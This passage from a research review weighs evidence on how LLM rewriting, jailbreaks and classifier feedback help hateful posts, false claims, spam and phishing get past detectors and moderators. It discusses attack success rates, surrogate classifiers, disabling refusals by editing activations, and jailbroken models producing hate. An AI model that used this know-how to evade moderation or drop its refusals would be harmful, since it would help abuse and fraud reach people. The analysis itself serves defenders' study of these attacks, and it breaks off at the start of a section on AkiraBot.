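| Group only hinted at | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Group and hostility both veiled | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64% |

If only 64% of the vaguest texts convey the hostile position, as the last column indicates, a perfect detector should flag about 64% of them. The average system therefore caught at most a third of the texts it should have, which is still poor but better than 21% suggests. These results leave out false alarms, so a program that flagged every text would score 100%.

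Letting such a text through is sometimes correct. Su and colleagues call their texts "policy-compliant", meaning that the texts avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats. A detector should allow them on a platform that bans only explicit violations.

Su and colleagues also tested why the models failed. When they added the argument's unstated premise to the vaguest texts, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but don't make the inference that leads to it. That is plausible, but the added premise openly accuses the group, so the model no longer had to detect implied hostility.

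### Two simulated hate campaigns

Shen and colleagues also simulated two hate campaigns, in which an attacker automates both writing hateful posts and getting them past a detector. Both campaigns started from 120 machine-written texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught.

In the first campaign, the attacker had score access and used five existing methods, which change letters, words or whole sentences. TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack from 2019, was the most successful, changing the label of about 97% of the texts with 207 to 329 queries per text. Only one method used an LLM, a small model called BLOOMZ-3B that paraphrased the whole text. It changed 82% to 94% of labels with 11 to 19 queries per text.

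Shen and colleagues had annotators check whether a sample of the altered texts was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. Only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases passed. Texts altered by a version of TextFooler that could not change group names passed 95% to 100% of the time, and this version still changed 85% to 96% of labels. Multiplying the two rates for each detector gives a rough estimate of the share of texts that both changed the label and passed the check. This share is 29% to 42% for the paraphrases and 81% to 95% for the restricted word swaps.

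Even this check is lenient, because a text can remain hateful towards the same group but lose its specific message. That loss may not matter to someone who only wants many hostile posts.

In the second campaign, the attacker trained a local copy of the detector on its outputs, searched for changes that got texts past the copy, and then submitted each altered text to the real detector once. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 93% to 96% of test texts, but only 21% to 50% of the altered texts got past the real detector. Two classifiers can label nearly all ordinary texts the same way and still differ on texts that an attacker has altered just enough to cross the boundary of one of them.

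Shen and colleagues report that using the copy made the search 13 to 21 times faster. The figure of one query per text excludes the queries needed to build the copy, which was trained on several thousand labelled texts. When the copy was trained on only 100 texts, the success rate against TweetHate fell from 50% to 23%.

### The 2026 reproduction

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using the same requests and jailbreaks. They kept the six original models and added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each of the nine models produced 1,836 outputs, 16,524 in total.

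| Model | Hateful outputs, 2025 | Hateful outputs, 2026 | Refusals, 2025 | Refusals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,520 |
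| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | not tested | 6 |

The 2026 labels come from an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, because the team could not label so many texts by hand. Becker and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 100 outputs per model themselves, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 788 of the 900 outputs (87.6%). The judge labelled 58 harmless texts as hateful but only 19 hateful texts as harmless. Most of the remaining errors were refusals that it labelled as harmless answers.

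The judge's errors inflate its count of hateful outputs. It labelled 5,054 outputs hateful, but in the checked sample only 78.5% of the texts it labelled hateful actually were, and it caught 91.9% of the hateful texts. Correcting for both rates gives about 4,300 hateful outputs.

The errors also make some of the comparisons between years unreliable. Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT are downloaded models, and the team used the same versions as the original study, so the models cannot have become more hateful. Yet the number of OPT outputs judged hateful more than doubled. The judge was also least accurate on OPT, where its labels differed from human labels on 36% of the checked outputs, mostly because it labelled harmless text as hateful. The drop in refusals for these four models is just as hard to interpret, because Shen and colleagues did not release the outputs they had classed as refusals.

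The zeros are much more reliable, because a judge that tends to over-label text as hateful is unlikely to have missed hate in all 1,836 outputs of a model. The judge made no errors on the checked outputs of GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, and its errors on GPT-4 were all refusals that it labelled harmless.

The detector scores mostly held up. On the original human-labelled texts, TweetHate again came first (0.844), just ahead of Moderation and its successor, omni-Moderation (both 0.838). Human posts were again harder to classify than machine text. On the new texts, omni-Moderation was clearly best (0.891), but OpenAI made both that detector and the judge, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the shared origin helped. They also conclude that detectors still do worse on text from newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". For GPT-5-nano, doing worse can only mean more false alarms, because the judge found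 no hate in its texts that a detector could have missed.

All of these scores are best cases, because Becker and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that maximised its F1, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the texts. The F1-maximising thresholds also caused nearly every detector to wrongly flag many harmless statements about gay people, a problem that did not appear in the original study's results.

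Becker and colleagues reproduced the first campaign almost exactly using the same 120 texts, but they found a flaw in how Shen and colleagues had chosen them. Shen and colleagues had selected texts that Moderation scored above 0.055, then counted an attack as successful if the final score was below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, so they counted as successes even before they were changed. With 120 newly drawn texts, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average.

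The flaw explains only part of that fall, because it affected only Moderation, and success rates also fell against Perspective and for most attacks on TweetHate. The original sample also contained too few jailbroken texts, and 120 texts is a small enough number for chance to affect the results. The ranking of the attacks barely changed, and word swaps remained the most effective.

Omni-Moderation resisted most attacks somewhat better than the older model. The clearest gain was against the restricted word swaps, which kept the most hatred intact, where the success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. But even the weakest attack, which only misspells words, got 67% of the fresh texts past the new model.

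The quality of the LLM paraphrases is less certain in the new study. Becker and colleagues read ten per detector and judged three, seven and eight of them as hateful as the original texts. This is a better result overall than in the original study, but the samples are very small. They suggest that safety training in BLOOMZ-3B may explain the failures, but the limited skill of a small, old model could explain them just as well. The results are therefore weak evidence about paraphrases by a stronger LLM.

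### Refusals and euphemisms as protection

Refusals gave real protection in the 2026 study, but how much did not depend simply on whether a model was hosted or downloadable. Of two downloadable models, GPT-OSS produced no hateful outputs, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 and refused only six times. Developers' training choices evidently matter. The three models that produced no hateful outputs withstood two known jailbreaks, but other jailbreaks might succeed.

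After release, a company that hosts a model can still block a jailbreak for everyone, and one of the two jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues used no longer works on GPT-3.5. But nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, and its owner can alter it. Pletenev and colleagues disabled refusals in Llama 3 and Qwen3 by modifying the models' internal activations. Refusals in downloadable models therefore stop casual users but not determined ones with some technical skill.

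Language models may not refuse attackers who want a text reworded. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each. It refused 232 of 70,041 times (0.3%), but it tended to soften the language. Ten language experts rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Of the sentences they rated taboo, 15.6% were still taboo after paraphrasing and 51.6% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite.

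*ToxiGAN* (2026) suggests that safety training makes GPT-4 and Llama 3 reluctant to write openly toxic text, even when instructed to. It adds that less restricted models such as Mistral may have learned a bias towards politeness. A jailbreak seems to overcome any such bias easily, given Mistral's 1,253 hateful outputs.

If the model softens an insult, the rewrite fails a sender who needs it to hurt. But this offers less protection than the figures appear to show, because Ferrara and colleagues measured how offensive the language was, not whether the sentence still demeaned anyone. Some of their originals used a slur without attacking its target, so a milder word leaves nothing harmful. In others, the contempt may survive in politer words, which would make the text harder to detect. They also asked only for a paraphrase, so their results show the model's default behaviour, not what it does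 when a user insists on keeping the tone.

Safety training also seems to restrict open hatred more than implied hatred. Su and colleagues found that asking an LLM directly for veiled hostility did not work well, partly because of safety training, but they still built their benchmark with LLMs by dividing the work into steps. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, another downloadable model, to write the two vaguer versions. The abuse that models produce most readily may therefore also be the abuse that detectors are most likely to miss.

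## Why fluent rewriting does not by itself control a classifier

An LLM asked to reword a post picks words that read well and fit the request. It doesn't see the score that the classifier will give those words, so good writing and the right label can come apart. The argument for this gap has four premises:

1. An LLM can produce many faithful rewrites of a text.
2. The classifier mislabels some of them.
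3. The attacker can't tell which ones by reading them.
4. Finding one takes feedback from the classifier, a similar classifier to practise on, or a target so weak that almost any rewrite will do.

Let $q(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the LLM turns the text $x$ into the rewrite $x'$, and let $E(x)$ be the set of rewrites that count as evasions. A single rewrite then succeeds with probability

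$$p_x = \sum_{x' \in E(x)} q(x' \mid x)$$

A more fluent model has a different $q$, but fluency alone doesn't move $q$ towards $E(x)$. With feedback, the attacker can keep drawing rewrites and stop when one works. If the feedback also shows what to change, the attacker can use it to improve $q$ itself.

### Whether faithful rewrites get the wrong label

An LLM can faithfully rewrite a claim containing one name and one date in many ways, because it can reword everything else. Abusive text has fewer faithful rewrites, because a model may refuse to rewrite it or may soften it. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of model matters. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts, including fraud, insults and pornography, that had slipped past moderation on real platforms until users reported them. An LLM rewrote the posts in groups of similar ones for 12 rounds. After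 each round, it received the moderator's decisions and written reasons. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator passed it and an LLM judge still recognised the harmful intent.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the attack succeeded on 73.0% of posts when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did worst because it refused, issued a warning or wrote an acceptable version in 79% of cases, not because of poor writing. Jian and colleagues changed the judge along with the rewriting model, so stricter judging may explain some of the remaining difference. But attackers can choose a model that complies, so platforms can't rely on refusals for protection.

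A more serious objection is that an evading rewrite may not exist. If a classifier judged meaning perfectly, it would give every faithful rewrite the same label as the original, and $E(x)$ would be empty however many rewrites the attacker tried. Even an error rate above zero doesn't guarantee that an evading rewrite exists, because a classifier could miss 10% of abusive posts and still catch every faithful rewrite of a particular post.

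Current classifiers are far from the ideal. Jian and colleagues tested seven large models as moderators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the attack succeeded on 73% to 89% of the posts. The same moderators missed 32% to 43% of the posts before any rewriting, which is less surprising given that every post had already evaded one moderation system. The attack's success rate varied widely by subject. Against GPT-5.5, it was 47% for abusive posts and 98% for posts about gambling and fraud.

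These figures don't measure the effect of fluency alone, because many of the rewrites also used sound-alike or split-up Chinese characters. The LLM judge also made errors in both directions. In a human check, 16% of the rewrites it had accepted no longer conveyed the harmful intent, while 77% of those it had rejected still did. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported. Jian and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but when the judge accepts 80% of all rewrites, few are left for it to have wrongly rejected.

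### What a classifier's score is worth

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether an LLM could use a classifier's scores. They gave three open models, all small by today's standards, 643 hateful Twitter posts that a BERT hate-speech classifier scored at 0.79 on average. The LLM had up to 50 updates to bring each post's score below 0.5, and it could see its earlier attempts and their scores.

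When the models could edit freely, they succeeded on 75% (Mistral-7B), 91% (Mixtral-8x7B) and 97% (OpenChat 3.5) of the posts, after four to seven updates on average. When each step could change at most ten characters, the rates fell to 70%, 77% and 45%. OpenChat's rate fell the most because it had made the largest changes, and some of its free edits had reversed the meaning of the sentence. Struppek and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so 97% is an upper limit on its success rate for edits that preserved the meaning.

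The instructions were to make small character changes rather than paraphrase, so the experiment is better evidence about feedback than about fluency. It also has no version without scores, so it can't show how many posts would have passed the classifier if they had been edited without that feedback.

TREPAT, a system that Przybyła and colleagues built the same year, starts from fluent rewrites. In early trials they found the raw output "usually not directly useful", because an LLM changes many things at once when a single change may be enough. TREPAT therefore breaks the rewrites into separate changes and uses the classifier's score to choose which to keep. Przybyła and colleagues limited it to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social platforms let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. They also tested a simpler version that submits each rephrased passage whole. The table shows the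 results against BERT, with meaning similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Average length | Whole rewrites: labels changed | Whole rewrites: similarity | Selected changes: labels changed | Selected changes: similarity | Best word swaps: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 words | 56% | 0.54 | 39% | 0.71 | 35% |
| Fact-checking claims with evidence | 41 words | 64% | 0.73 | 44% | 0.82 | 31% |
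| Rumour threads | 320 words | 17% | 0.69 | 14% | 0.87 | 6% |
| News articles | 709 words | 30% | 0.90 | 19% | 0.94 | 11% |

Rewriting the whole text changed the classifier's label more often in every task, but changing only selected parts kept more of the meaning. Similarity to the original is high for news articles partly because most of each article was left unchanged.

The 64% success rate for fact-checking came from a search that tried multiple rewrites of each claim, so it doesn't contradict the remark about raw output. Trying about a dozen raw rewrites often works even though a typical one fails. Whole rewrites used an average of 25 queries per claim, and if every failed attack used all 50 queries, the successful ones averaged about 12.

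Using a larger classifier did not protect consistently against rewriting. On fact-checking, rewriting whole texts changed 79% of the labels from an older type of neural network and 55% of those from Gemma 7B, the largest model in the test. On propaganda, it changed about 75% of the labels from each model, although the rewrites that changed Gemma's labels kept little of the original meaning (a score of 0.41).

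Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best word-swapping method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text for keeping the meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and for sounding natural in 40% to 59%. In one pair, the claim that the mythical horse Sleipnir has eight legs became "eight hooves" in TREPAT's version and "six legs" in the other. These preferences don't show what share of TREPAT's rewrites would pass a strict check, because both texts in a pair may have lost the meaning.

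TREPAT also needs a numerical score, which a platform's users don't normally see. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement so that platforms could test their own classifiers with the system but attackers could not use it directly.

### What repeated tries should achieve

Without a score, an attacker can still submit one rewrite after another and stop when one gets through. Suppose, to take an invented example, that each rewrite succeeds with probability 0.15 and that the results are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is

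$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

If each rewrite had an independent chance of evading the classifier, a mediocre rewriter with ten tries would do better than an excellent one with a single try. Real attackers should expect less benefit from extra tries, because rewrites of one text make the same claim about the same people. If the classifier responds to the claim and not to its wording, it will catch all of them.

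Now suppose that posts differ. For 20% of them, a rewrite succeeds with probability 0.55, and for the other 80% with probability 0.05. The average for a single try is still 0.15, but the chance of success within ten tries is

$$0.2\,(1 - 0.45^{10}) + 0.8\,(1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52$$

Almost all the easy posts get past the classifier, most within a few tries, and the remaining tries go to the hard ones. After one failure, the chance that the next rewrite succeeds drops from 15% to about 10%, because the post is now more likely to be hard.

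For any given average chance of success on one try, variation between texts lowers the overall chance of success in $n$ tries. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the chance that all $n$ tries fail on a text is $(1-p)^n$, which is convex in $p$, the chance that one try succeeds. Texts do vary in how easily they can be attacked. *From Insight to Exploit* reports that different attacks tended to succeed on the same texts.

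An attacker can respond by asking the LLM for more varied rewrites or by changing the approach after each failure. A platform can make later attempts harder, for instance by looking more closely at accounts with several flagged messages.

### Ten tries against fact-checking systems

Bethany and colleagues ran an experiment very close to this example. They had GPT-4o rewrite political claims, drawn from a set of 500, so that fact-checking systems would label false claims true or true claims false. The attacker saw only the system's decision and could query it ten times per claim. Three of the four targets, the commercial service Perplexity and the research systems ICL and Verifact, search the web for evidence and have an LLM judge the claim against it. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for matching words.

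In the full attack, a second LLM agent revised the rewriting instructions after each failure, using all the earlier attempts. Another version used only the latest attempt, and a third never changed its instructions. Bethany and colleagues discuss this last version as a test of single attempts, but they allowed it ten queries, like the others, so it tests how well the attack works when it can choose among several rewrites but can't use failures to guide new ones.

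| Attack | Perplexity | ICL | Verifact | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word or character substitution | 1.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 26.6% |
| LLM rewriting, fixed instructions | 14.6% | 20.1% | 35.9% | 95.0% |
| LLM rewriting, revised from the latest attempt | 18.1% | 25.0% | 39.6% | 93.1% |
| LLM rewriting, revised from all attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 40.3% | 97.0% |

Most of the attack's success came from selecting among repeated tries. With fixed instructions, ten tries succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims on the modern systems. Revising the instructions added another 4 to 10 percentage points, with the largest gain on ICL, but the attack still failed on most claims. Ten independent tries would produce the fixed-instruction results if each had a 1.6% to 4.4% chance of success, far below the 15% in the invented example.

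The timing of the successes suggests that some claims were much easier to disguise than others. In the full attack, 60% to 75% of the eventual successes came within four tries. If all claims had been equally vulnerable on every try, that share would have been about 45% on the modern systems. Since the revised instructions should have improved later tries, the slowdown probably means the remaining claims were hard to disguise.

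Word substitution attacks need scores, which the fact-checking systems don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a local classifier trained on similar claims. The low figures for these attacks, including the 3.9%, therefore reflect how poorly the altered texts carried over to a different system, as well as any weakness of word substitution itself.

Fluent rewriting is very nearly enough against ClaimBuster, a weak target, but the 97% figure partly depends on what counts as an error. Once the wording changed, ClaimBuster often returned a result of too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as wrong. That result helps someone who only wants a false claim to escape the label "false", but not someone who needs it labeled "true".

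It is also uncertain whether the modern systems preserve meaning. Bethany and colleagues used human ratings of 200 practice pairs to set their similarity thresholds, but people didn't check the successful rewrites. Those rewrites contained more hedging words, such as "reportedly", which can change a claim's meaning. It can be true that someone reportedly did something even if they never did it. The checks, one of which used GPT-4o to judge whether the core assertion had changed, may have missed some of these shifts.

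### Guessing, or sending everything

An attacker may not know exactly which rewrites will work, but an LLM can make a good guess because it can classify text too. *From Insight to Exploit* presents an attack that uses this ability. One LLM explains why a text would receive its label, and others use the explanation to plan and write a new version. A variant that needs less computation leaves the planning to a single LLM. Both attacks use only the classifier's labels as feedback, for up to eight rounds. Against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims, the two attacks changed 25% to 100% of the labels, depending on the task. An older LLM attack with fixed instructions, such as adding typos or paraphrasing, changed at most about 1%.

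That 1% directly supports the view that unguided rewriting achieves little against a capable classifier. But the guided attack also had notable success before it received any feedback on a rewrite, which counts against the view that feedback is essential. In the main tests, the same model wrote the texts and classified them, so the attacker was in effect consulting a copy of the target. That can't fully explain the attack's success, because GPT-4o also changed 48% to 93% of Llama-3-70B's labels.

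The quality of these rewrites is the main reason for doubt. On inspection, the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive than the originals, and placeholders often replaced the links and phone numbers in the spam. An attacker can put a phone number back, but hostility is harder to restore without bringing back the words that the classifier recognised. The highest success rates against GPT-4o, 92% and 97%, were for hate speech, where softening a text can easily make the classifier's supposedly wrong label correct.

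Some attackers don't need to know which rewrite will work. In the first invented example, a person who posts ten versions at once gets 1.5 of them through on average. This suits a harassment campaign, in which any delivered copy will do. But the other eight or nine posts are flagged, and because they share the same message, they make both the message and the account easier to find.

### Practising on another classifier

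An attacker who can't query the target may practise on a different classifier and hope that the results transfer. How often this works varies widely between studies. TextFooler's altered film reviews rarely fooled a second classifier, and Shen and colleagues, who practised on trained copies of the detectors, got at most half of their texts past the real ones. *From Insight to Exploit*, however, reports that 68% to 100% of its successful rewrites also fooled other, mostly smaller classifiers.

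Jian and colleagues tested transfer between leading LLMs by submitting 1,000 final rewrites, tuned against one moderator, to two others without further changes. The success rate on the new moderators was 66% to 73% of the rate on the original one. This comparison doesn't account for posts the new moderators would have missed anyway, so it may overstate transfer.

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Success of rewrites tuned on another moderator | Success of rewrites tuned on this moderator |
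|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7% to 52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3% to 52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9% to 55.4% | 73.0% |

Rewrites tuned on a different moderator did 14 to 21 points better than the original posts, while rewrites tuned on the target moderator did 36 to 41 points better. Tuning on a different moderator therefore gave the attacker roughly 40% to 50% of the benefit of tuning on the target. This comparison is approximate because the 14 to 21 point gains come from samples, but it supports the view that feedback from the target is valuable and that an attacker still gains something without it.

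Much of the variation between studies probably comes from differences in how they change the text. Unlike a few word swaps, a full rewrite can remove features that many classifiers rely on. If it removes the abuse itself, every classifier will change its label, and the new label will be correct. *From Insight to Exploit* reports 100% transfer for hate speech, as one would expect if many of the texts were no longer hateful.

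When Becker and colleagues repeated the experiments with trained copies, altered texts again carried over to the real detectors. Attacks that used a copy's internal workings did slightly better than attacks that used only its output.

The full set used to build a copy contained 7,282 texts. Collecting that many labels from Google's Perspective takes about two hours at the free limit of one request per second. Copies built from small sets worked much less well against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against the other two detectors.

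### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Stronger LLMs should help attackers guess more accurately why a classifier flagged a text, produce more varied rewrites and keep more of the meaning. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, so their 20% to 40% may understate what a current one could do. But operators can use stronger models too, and the newest models may refuse to help the attacker. In tests by Jian and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest unaltered posts as a moderator and was the least useful rewriter.

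An attacker with ten accounts and ten posts per account gets 100 tries, but the extra tries help less if the texts that remain are the hard ones. Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten queries would have added less than two percentage points to their success rates. Against systems like theirs, more accounts would mainly let an attacker send more messages, rather than help with a message that is hard to get through.

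An exact local copy of the classifier helps an attacker much more. The attacker can read its scores and submit as many texts as the hardware allows without risking an account, which makes attacks like TREPAT possible. Operators who use a downloadable model unmodified give attackers this advantage. If they add private training data or a private policy, the attacker has only a similar classifier, which the results above suggest is considerably less useful. Detailed explanations of moderation decisions could also help attackers, since the feedback in EvoHarmBench included the moderators' written reasons.

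Attackers can usually afford the rewriting. The attack by Bethany and colleagues cost 30 to 50 cents per claim, and those in *From Insight to Exploit* cost 1.5 to 7 cents per text on GPT-4o. Even 50 cents is trivial for one important message, but at that price a spammer who wants a different text for each of a million recipients would pay $500,000.

Fluent rewriting gives an attacker less control over a classifier when the text must say something specific, because fewer rewrites will serve the purpose. It also gives less control when the attacker needs one particular label, or when the operator changes the text before classifying it, as in a defence that Bethany and colleagues tested. Delayed or hidden decisions may matter most for an attacker who relies on repeated attempts. If a platform quietly limits who can see a post, the sender may not know for hours whether the rewrite worked, and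 can't tell when to stop.

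## Rewritten spam and phishing, in tests and in use

Spam is the easiest kind of text to reword past a filter, because an LLM can change nearly everything except the offer and the link. A reworded rumour still has to make the same claim, and a reworded insult still has to offend. A softer tone may even help the spammer, because a calm sales pitch reads more like ordinary business mail.

Rewriting works well against word-count filters because it can replace the words that most affect the score. Swapping a word that is twenty times as common in spam for a neutral one lowers the score by about 3.0, and the spammer doesn't have to pad the message with words common in legitimate mail, as earlier attackers did. Phishing, which means posing as a trusted organisation to get someone's password or money, is a little harder to rewrite because the message must still appear to come from that organisation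 and ask for the password or money.

### Variety and targeted evasion

Some filters look for repetition instead of suspicious words. If many people receive the same message and some of them report it, the filter can block the remaining copies regardless of wording. A sender can get around this by using an LLM to word each copy differently. This is easy to confuse with targeted evasion, in which the attacker looks for wording that a particular classifier gets wrong.

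Suppose a spammer has a million recipients, and a content classifier passes 10% of rewrites of the message. If the spammer sends everyone the same rewrite, there is a 10% chance that all million copies get through and a 90% chance that none do. If each recipient gets a different rewrite, about 100,000 get through. The classifier passes 10% of copies on average either way, but sending different rewrites makes the outcome more predictable.

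If an added filter blocks any text after its first 1,000 copies, the single rewrite has a 10% chance of delivering 1,000 messages, or 100 on average. The varied rewrites still deliver about 100,000.

If a spammer instead tests rewrites until one passes the classifier and then sends that one to everybody, the repetition filter also stops it after 1,000 copies. Reaching all one million recipients would take 1,000 different rewrites that pass. At a 10% success rate, finding them would take about 10,000 test messages.

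### Old spam, reworded for SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested rewritten spam against SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. They took 2,399 spam e-mails from SpamAssassin's public collection, which is almost 20 years old, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the ones the filter caught to sound less like spam while keeping their links. The model got no feedback from the filter.

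They ran the test once with the original headers (the technical lines that accompany an e-mail) and once with only basic headers such as the date, sender and subject.

| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mails sent | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Missed without any rewriting | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Caught e-mails sent again after LLM rewriting | 1,135 | 137 |
| Of these, missed | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |
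| Caught e-mails missed after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |

The 73.7% figure in Josten and Weis's abstract comes from 137 messages in a setting where SpamAssassin missed 91% of unaltered spam. They also report that 95.8% of the e-mails in that setting got through, but 1,902 of those 2,003 did so without rewriting. When the messages kept their original headers, rewriting raised the share of spam that got through from 38.3% to 42.8%. SpamAssassin still caught nine in ten of those rewrites, presumably because rewording the body doesn't change any evidence in the headers.

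Josten and Weis ran the filter in its default configuration and don't mention training it on a user's own mail, which Bayesian filters normally learn from. A well-trained filter might have caught more of the original spam, but it could have caught either more or fewer of the rewrites.

For the word-replacement test, they listed more than 750 spam-like words and swapped each for a milder alternative. Almost no messages got through, probably because the rest of each message stayed the same. Hotoğlu and colleagues also found a small effect when they replaced the most spam-like words with synonyms, which lowered a neural spam filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 96.3%. Many of those words had no synonym.

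The rewrites had an average embedding similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, but nobody checked whether they would still lead to sales. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%.

Rewriting 1,443 messages cost $2.45, or 0.17 cents each. At that price, a million different messages would cost about $1,700, compared with $500,000 for the feedback-driven attack on fact-checkers. A spammer could therefore afford to vary every message, but not to run a long search for each one.

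### Phishing in a calmer tone

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) sent 600 phishing and 600 legitimate e-mails from public collections through Gmail's spam filter, the commercial security product Proofpoint, and the open-source filter SpamAssassin. They also trained several simple classifiers of their own. GPT-4o then rewrote the subject and body of each phishing e-mail to sound more routine while asking for the same information. It produced one version from instructions alone and another with three worked examples that the researchers had prepared to get past detectors.

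| Share of phishing e-mails missed | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5% | 13.7% | 30.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5.2% | 14.2% | 23.3% |

Afane and colleagues mainly report accuracy, which makes the effect of rewriting look smaller because half the e-mails were legitimate and unchanged. Gmail's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, while the number of phishing e-mails it missed rose from 11 to 117. All three established filters still caught more than three quarters of the rewritten phishing e-mails.

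The worked examples nearly tripled the number of rewrites Gmail missed, so part of the attack's success came from the people who wrote them. The examples made almost no difference on a second collection of 400 longer fraud e-mails, where Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 rewrites made without examples and 51 made with them.

SpamAssassin caught 96% of the unaltered phishing in this test but only 62% of the unaltered spam in the test by Josten and Weis, even with the original headers, so neither study's figures show how well the program works in general. GPT-4o refused almost everything for Josten and Weis but did the rewriting for Afane and colleagues, so its refusals evidently depended on how the researchers phrased the request.

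It is also unclear how well the rewritten e-mails would work as phishing. In one example, a threat with a deadline becomes a routine notice that the reader could easily ignore. Afane and colleagues argue that a calm message makes recipients less suspicious, which is plausible, but they didn't test this on recipients. A rewrite that gets past the filter can still leave the attacker worse off if fewer people respond to it.

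### Whether newer classifiers lose less

Measurements only partly support the idea that newer classifiers lose less accuracy when an LLM rewrites a message. There is good reason to expect this because a transformer, unlike naive Bayes, processes words in context, so it could recognise a request for a password even after the alarming words around it are gone.

In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026), Liu and Stirewalt of Washington State University tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using a collection of about 82,000 labelled e-mails. The model detected 99.7% of unaltered phishing e-mails. Detection fell to 88.0% when an LLM running on a local computer rewrote them in polished professional language. Adding harmless words lowered detection less, to 95.9% when the words came at the start and 99.0% when they came at the end.

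DistilBERT therefore lost 11.7 percentage points. In the test by Afane and colleagues, naive Bayes lost 25 points when the rewriting model was given worked examples and 8 when it was given only instructions. DistilBERT looks sturdier than naive Bayes in the first comparison and weaker in the second, but the two studies also used different e-mails and LLMs. Liu and Stirewalt don't report how many e-mails they rewrote, how often DistilBERT flagged legitimate mail or whether anyone checked that the rewrites kept their purpose.

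Rewriting also helped phishing e-mails evade LLMs used as classifiers in 2024. Afane and colleagues tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on sets of 400 phishing e-mails. In one set, the models missed between 1% and 4% of the e-mails before rewriting, and between 12% and 31% after rewriting with examples.

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, used an LLM to turn 3,300 e-mails into 19,800 variants of different lengths, mentioning either well-known or invented organisations. Two models then labelled each e-mail as phishing, spam or valid. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate on the variants or up to 2 points better. When given only the subject and body, Gemini labelled 33 phishing e-mails as valid across originals and variants, compared with 1,190 for Qwen.

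Gemini's cautious labelling also led it to mark 398 valid e-mails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. The variants weren't designed to evade detection. Generating them removed garbled characters and leftover formatting code, which may have made some easier to classify than the originals.

Both models labelled most ordinary spam as valid. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between spam and legitimate marketing. The wording of an advertisement may not show whether the recipient asked for it, so better language understanding would not necessarily improve spam filtering.

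Toth and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Pajola and colleagues, in which simple classifiers trained on old mail lost up to 40 points of accuracy on LLM-written e-mails. Older methods may therefore look weak partly because their training data is old. When Afane and colleagues retrained their simple classifiers on a mixture that included LLM rewrites, accuracy on rewritten e-mails rose by 10 to 13 points.

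### AkiraBot

The best-documented case of LLM-written spam in use comes from *AkiraBot*, a 2025 report by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. The team found archives containing the code and logs of a program that had been posting advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites since September 2024. They promoted a dubious service that promised better search rankings.

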